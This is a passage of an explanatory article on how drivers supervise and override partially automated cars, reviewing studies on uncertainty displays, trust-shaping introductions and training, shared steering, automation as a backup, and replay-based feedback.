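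In a 2013 experiment that Wintersberger, Janotta and colleagues (2021) cite, Helldin and colleagues used a more detailed display, with seven bars in the instrument cluster showing how certain the car was. Drivers with the bars took over faster than those without them, and could also spend longer on other tasks. This would be expected if drivers were directing their attention to the moments when it was needed, since a general increase in caution would have left them less time for those tasks.

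Such displays take effort to read, and a driver who has to keep checking one is still supervising the car. In a later simulator experiment, a visual display of uncertainty led to safer takeovers but significantly increased drivers' workload and made it harder for them to do other things.

These results are better evidence about missed overrides than about unneeded ones. Suppose the car makes 1,000 manoeuvres, ten of them wrong, and the symbol lights up for eight of the errors and for 50 of the sound manoeuvres. A driver who takes over whenever it lights up would catch eight errors and needlessly interrupt the car 50 times. The symbol would still be useful if it prompted the driver to check the road before deciding whether to take over.

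An uncertainty display also cannot reveal an error if the car registers no uncertainty. A car following a false lane marking may show full confidence as it leaves its lane. The Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia had cruise control designed to ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so there might have been no uncertainty to display. A driver who has learned to rely on the display may be less prepared for such an error than one who never had it.

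Other research on displays measures what people want or how they feel. Wintersberger and colleagues had 21 people ride in a fully automated car in virtual reality, then asked another 56 to watch videos and choose which objects they wanted feedback about. People wanted to know the car's status and intentions, preferably through a visual display, and the amount of feedback they wanted was related to their trust in the car. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics showing how certain the car was about pedestrians and other vehicles. Repeated exposure improves on a single session, but participants rated their trust, sense of safety and mental effort without having to decide whether to take over.

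### Introductions that raise or lower trust

Drivers form expectations of an automated system before they first switch it on. Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people one of two introductions to a simulated Level 3 car. According to *Human Factors Research*, an article by the simulator company Realtime Technologies, one introduction emphasized the benefits of automation and the other also reminded people of what could go wrong. Participants then took a 17-minute motorway drive with three notable situations. They had to take over in the second to avoid a collision, but could choose whether to take over in the other two.

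People who received the trust-raising introduction spent less time looking at the road and the instruments than the other group. In the critical situation, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, and their smallest time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle (30% of the group, according to Realtime Technologies), while nobody in the other group did. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the introductions made no difference.

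The reminder of what could go wrong therefore reduced missed overrides. It is unclear whether it also caused unneeded ones, because accounts of the two situations where taking over was optional conflict. Realtime Technologies reports that the lower-trust group took control voluntarily 2.5 times as often as the higher-trust group. According to the abstract of Körber and colleagues' paper, the odds of overruling the car were instead 3.65 to 5 times higher in the higher-trust group.

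If the company's account is right, the reminder acted like the general warning in the invented example and increased both correct and unneeded overrides. If the abstract is right, people who trusted the car less also made fewer unneeded overrides, which would be a much better result. It would also be strange, because people confident enough in the car to watch a film or play a game would presumably leave it alone.

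### Training that matches or contradicts the car

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for NHTSA, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) put 96 people in a modified Infiniti Q50 whose lane support had a weaker and a stronger setting. During training, the researchers told some participants that they would probably need to intervene, and others that they might need to only in rare circumstances. In each group, the training matched the car's setting for some people and contradicted it for others.

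Participants first drove 36 miles on public roads. Those who had heard that the system was highly capable had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever setting the car used. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3. Still, even over a 45-minute drive, a short description influenced drivers more than the car's actual abilities did.

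They then drove on a test track, where the researchers had them text, watch videos or just supervise the car. On the seventh of 12 runs, the car either drifted over the right-hand lane line or came up behind a slower vehicle after the vehicle between them swerved away. Neither the training nor the car's setting significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with the event. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in.

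Response time is a poor measure of supervision in the second event, because adaptive cruise control could slow the car by itself. Several drivers who were watching the road did not brake, and explained that they wanted to "see what the car would do." Where the car slowed enough, they were right not to brake. Waiting in the same way during the drift would have meant failing to override the car when they needed to. An average across both events cannot show whether training helped drivers distinguish the two situations. The two versions of the training also differed only in their information about steering, so drivers given one version had no reason to respond differently from those given the other when a slower vehicle appeared.

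The surprise had a clearer effect than the training. Afterwards, drivers' odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time halved, and they spent 8 percentage points less time looking away from the road while a video was playing, even though the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. Yet their trust ratings did not change significantly after the event, and rose over the study as a whole. Researchers relying on those ratings alone would have concluded that the surprise had no effect.

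Russell and colleagues recommend describing a system's abilities and limits as accurately as possible, but accurate descriptions may not be enough. When the stronger system was switched on, drivers who had been told, correctly, that it was highly capable looked away from the road 6.4 percentage points more than those who had been told that it was weak. Drivers still have to supervise a Level 2 car, and true information about how rarely it failed seems to have made these drivers worse at supervising it.

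### How quickly trust recovers

Trust can recover within minutes of a malfunction. In a simulator experiment at Ulm University, 31 people played Tetris while a car drove itself along a motorway, and they rated their trust after each overtaking manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the car reported a malfunction halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre.

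A second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether information could prevent the fall in trust after a malfunction. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections, such as those from the white side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car later malfunctioned, their trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among those without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Telling people about the fault did not significantly lower their initial trust. With only 11 or 12 people in each of these groups, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

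Preventing a fall in trust is desirable only if trust would otherwise have fallen too low. These malfunctions were mild, because the car announced them and stopped safely, so people may have been right to trust it again. They would have less reason to do so if the car had swerved without cause.

In the earlier example, the worse car was 50 times as likely as the better one to swerve without a hazard. Trust should recover much more slowly in that case, because each hazard-free situation without a swerve is only about 1.05 times as likely with the better car. A driver would need about 78 such situations to offset the evidence from one groundless swerve. Trust that recovers after a single overtaking manoeuvre may reflect relief more than an accurate judgement of the car's abilities.

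### Steering without switching the automation off

Drivers may hesitate to override a car if a small correction switches the whole system off. Some carmakers avoid this with shared, or cooperative, steering, which lets the driver move the car within its lane while the system keeps working. This makes unneeded overrides less of a nuisance, so drivers may be more likely to override the car when they need to.

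The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes the institute's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation in cars from Ford, General Motors (GM), Nissan/Infiniti or Tesla. The Ford and Nissan systems allow shared steering, while the GM and Tesla systems stop centring the car in its lane when the driver steers.

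Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of the same make as theirs. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line, and in a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. Participants said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

On the clear road, both groups gave similar answers about whether they would keep their hands off the wheel. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would when the trailer was close to the line, and 48% less likely when it had been weaving. They were therefore more prepared to intervene when there was a reason to, which is what a good measure should achieve.

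The owners' answers about steering are less encouraging. Those with shared steering were 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side when passing the trailer, but 36% more likely to say so on the empty road, where they had nothing to avoid. They may simply like to steer more. Still, a small adjustment on an empty road does little harm, especially if the system stays on.

Owners reported what they thought they would do, and nobody observed their driving. They had also chosen their own cars, so people who like to stay involved may have bought a Ford or a Nissan. Hands-free driving is a less likely explanation, because each group included one make that allowed it and one that did not. The percentages are relative, so a 48% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of owners to 26%, or from 4% to about 2%.

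Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, even when it did not. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller suggests that drivers without shared steering learn to avoid intervening because switching the system back on is annoying. The false belief could also be dangerous, because a Tesla owner who nudges the wheel and then relaxes may expect the car to keep to its lane when the steering support is off. The car would have to signal clearly that the support had switched off, or a driver who was right to override it could then make a new error.

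### Letting the person drive and the automation watch

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, had people drive while an eye-tracking camera monitored them, and the automation took over when they looked away for too long. This reversed the usual roles, in which people supervise a machine that rarely fails.

The experiment put 91 university students in a basic desktop simulator, and the researchers excluded two of them from the analysis. Some students supervised an automated car, with or without a hand on the wheel, while others drove with a backup or with no automation. During the drive, which lasted less than three minutes, everyone also did a memory task on a laptop beside the screen. The car came upon a fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle, and the researchers had programmed the automation to drive into both.

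Among the people supervising with their hands off the wheel, 10 of 13 did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of 13 when people had to keep a hand on the wheel. In the Volvo track experiments, by contrast, holding the wheel did not prevent crashes. Keeping a hand on the wheel did not make people look at the road more, so Cabrall and colleagues suggest that it reminded them that they might have to steer. Such a reminder may not have been enough for the Volvo drivers, who expected the car to act.

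Drivers with the backup were distracted 54% of the time, compared with 75% for supervisors and 53% for those driving without automation. Cabrall and colleagues also report that people failed to respond to obstacles in only 3% of cases with the backup, compared with 31% under supervision. These two failure rates measure different things, so the gap between them may exaggerate the benefit of reversing the roles. The researchers counted a failure for supervisors when they neither steered nor braked, but for drivers with the backup only when they hit the obstacle and seemed not to be trying to avoid it.

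The number of collisions gives a very different impression. One version of the backup took over whenever the driver looked away too long, and the other took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

| Group | People | Hit the tree | Hit the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup when the driver looked away | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| Backup when the driver looked away and danger was near | 25 | 20 | 13 |

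Drivers with a backup had 45 collisions in 102 encounters. In 19 of these, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation, and Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to technical faults. Because of a programming error, drivers had to look at the road for four seconds instead of two before they regained control. The motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead, so a driver could look up, see it and steer correctly without any effect.

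Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the more selective backup reduced needless interventions without making driving less safe, because the car spent no more time off the road. But time off the road doesn't account for collisions, and there were 33 with the more selective backup and 12 with the less selective one. The less selective backup slowed the car so often that some drivers may never have reached the motorcycle. The experiment is evidence that people stay more involved when they are driving, but it doesn't show that this backup would protect them.

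In some drives, the researchers hid the backup from participants, reasoning that people can't become dependent on something they don't know about. Hiding it did not significantly change how distracted they were. In a car that people own, it would also prevent calibration, because drivers couldn't judge when the backup would help. The first time the steering stopped responding to them, they would probably think it was faulty.

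When a person drives and the machine acts as backup, the machine also has to decide when to override. It can fail to correct a driver who is heading for a tree, or interrupt one who is steering round it. Someone therefore still has to count both kinds of mistake and make sure that an attentive driver can overrule the machine at once.

### Showing drivers whether they needed to override

Some drivers in these experiments learned from experience. Of the 13 people who supervised Cabrall and colleagues' simulator with their hands off the wheel, ten did nothing about the tree, but only two did nothing about the motorcycle that came later. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning but doubt that it would last on real roads, where hazards are much further apart. Drivers in the Infiniti also paid more attention after the surprise.

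In both cases, people learned from the event that they could not leave everything to the car. A driver who interrupts a sound manoeuvre does not get to learn that the car was right. If drivers learn only from the errors they experience, they will become more suspicious of the car but no better at recognizing when it is right.

A carmaker could supply the missing feedback after the trip. When the driver overrides the car, software could save the sensor data and simulate what would have happened without the override, as Waymo does for its test cars. The driver could then watch a short replay showing either the truck in the blind spot or the false lane marking that the car was following. The replays would have to include manoeuvres that the driver wrongly allowed to continue, even if they caused no harm.

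To test this, researchers could randomly assign owners to receive replays, written explanations or nothing for several months. They would then have all the owners ride in cars that made unfamiliar manoeuvres on a test track, some justified and some not, and count how many of each kind the owners overrode.

The replays could also mislead drivers. If the simulation wrongly shows that the car would have stopped in time, drivers will learn to wait when they should brake. A carmaker would have a reason to show owners the times when its car was right. Independent engineers would therefore need to check a sample of the replays against the original recordings, including some that the carmaker chose not to show.
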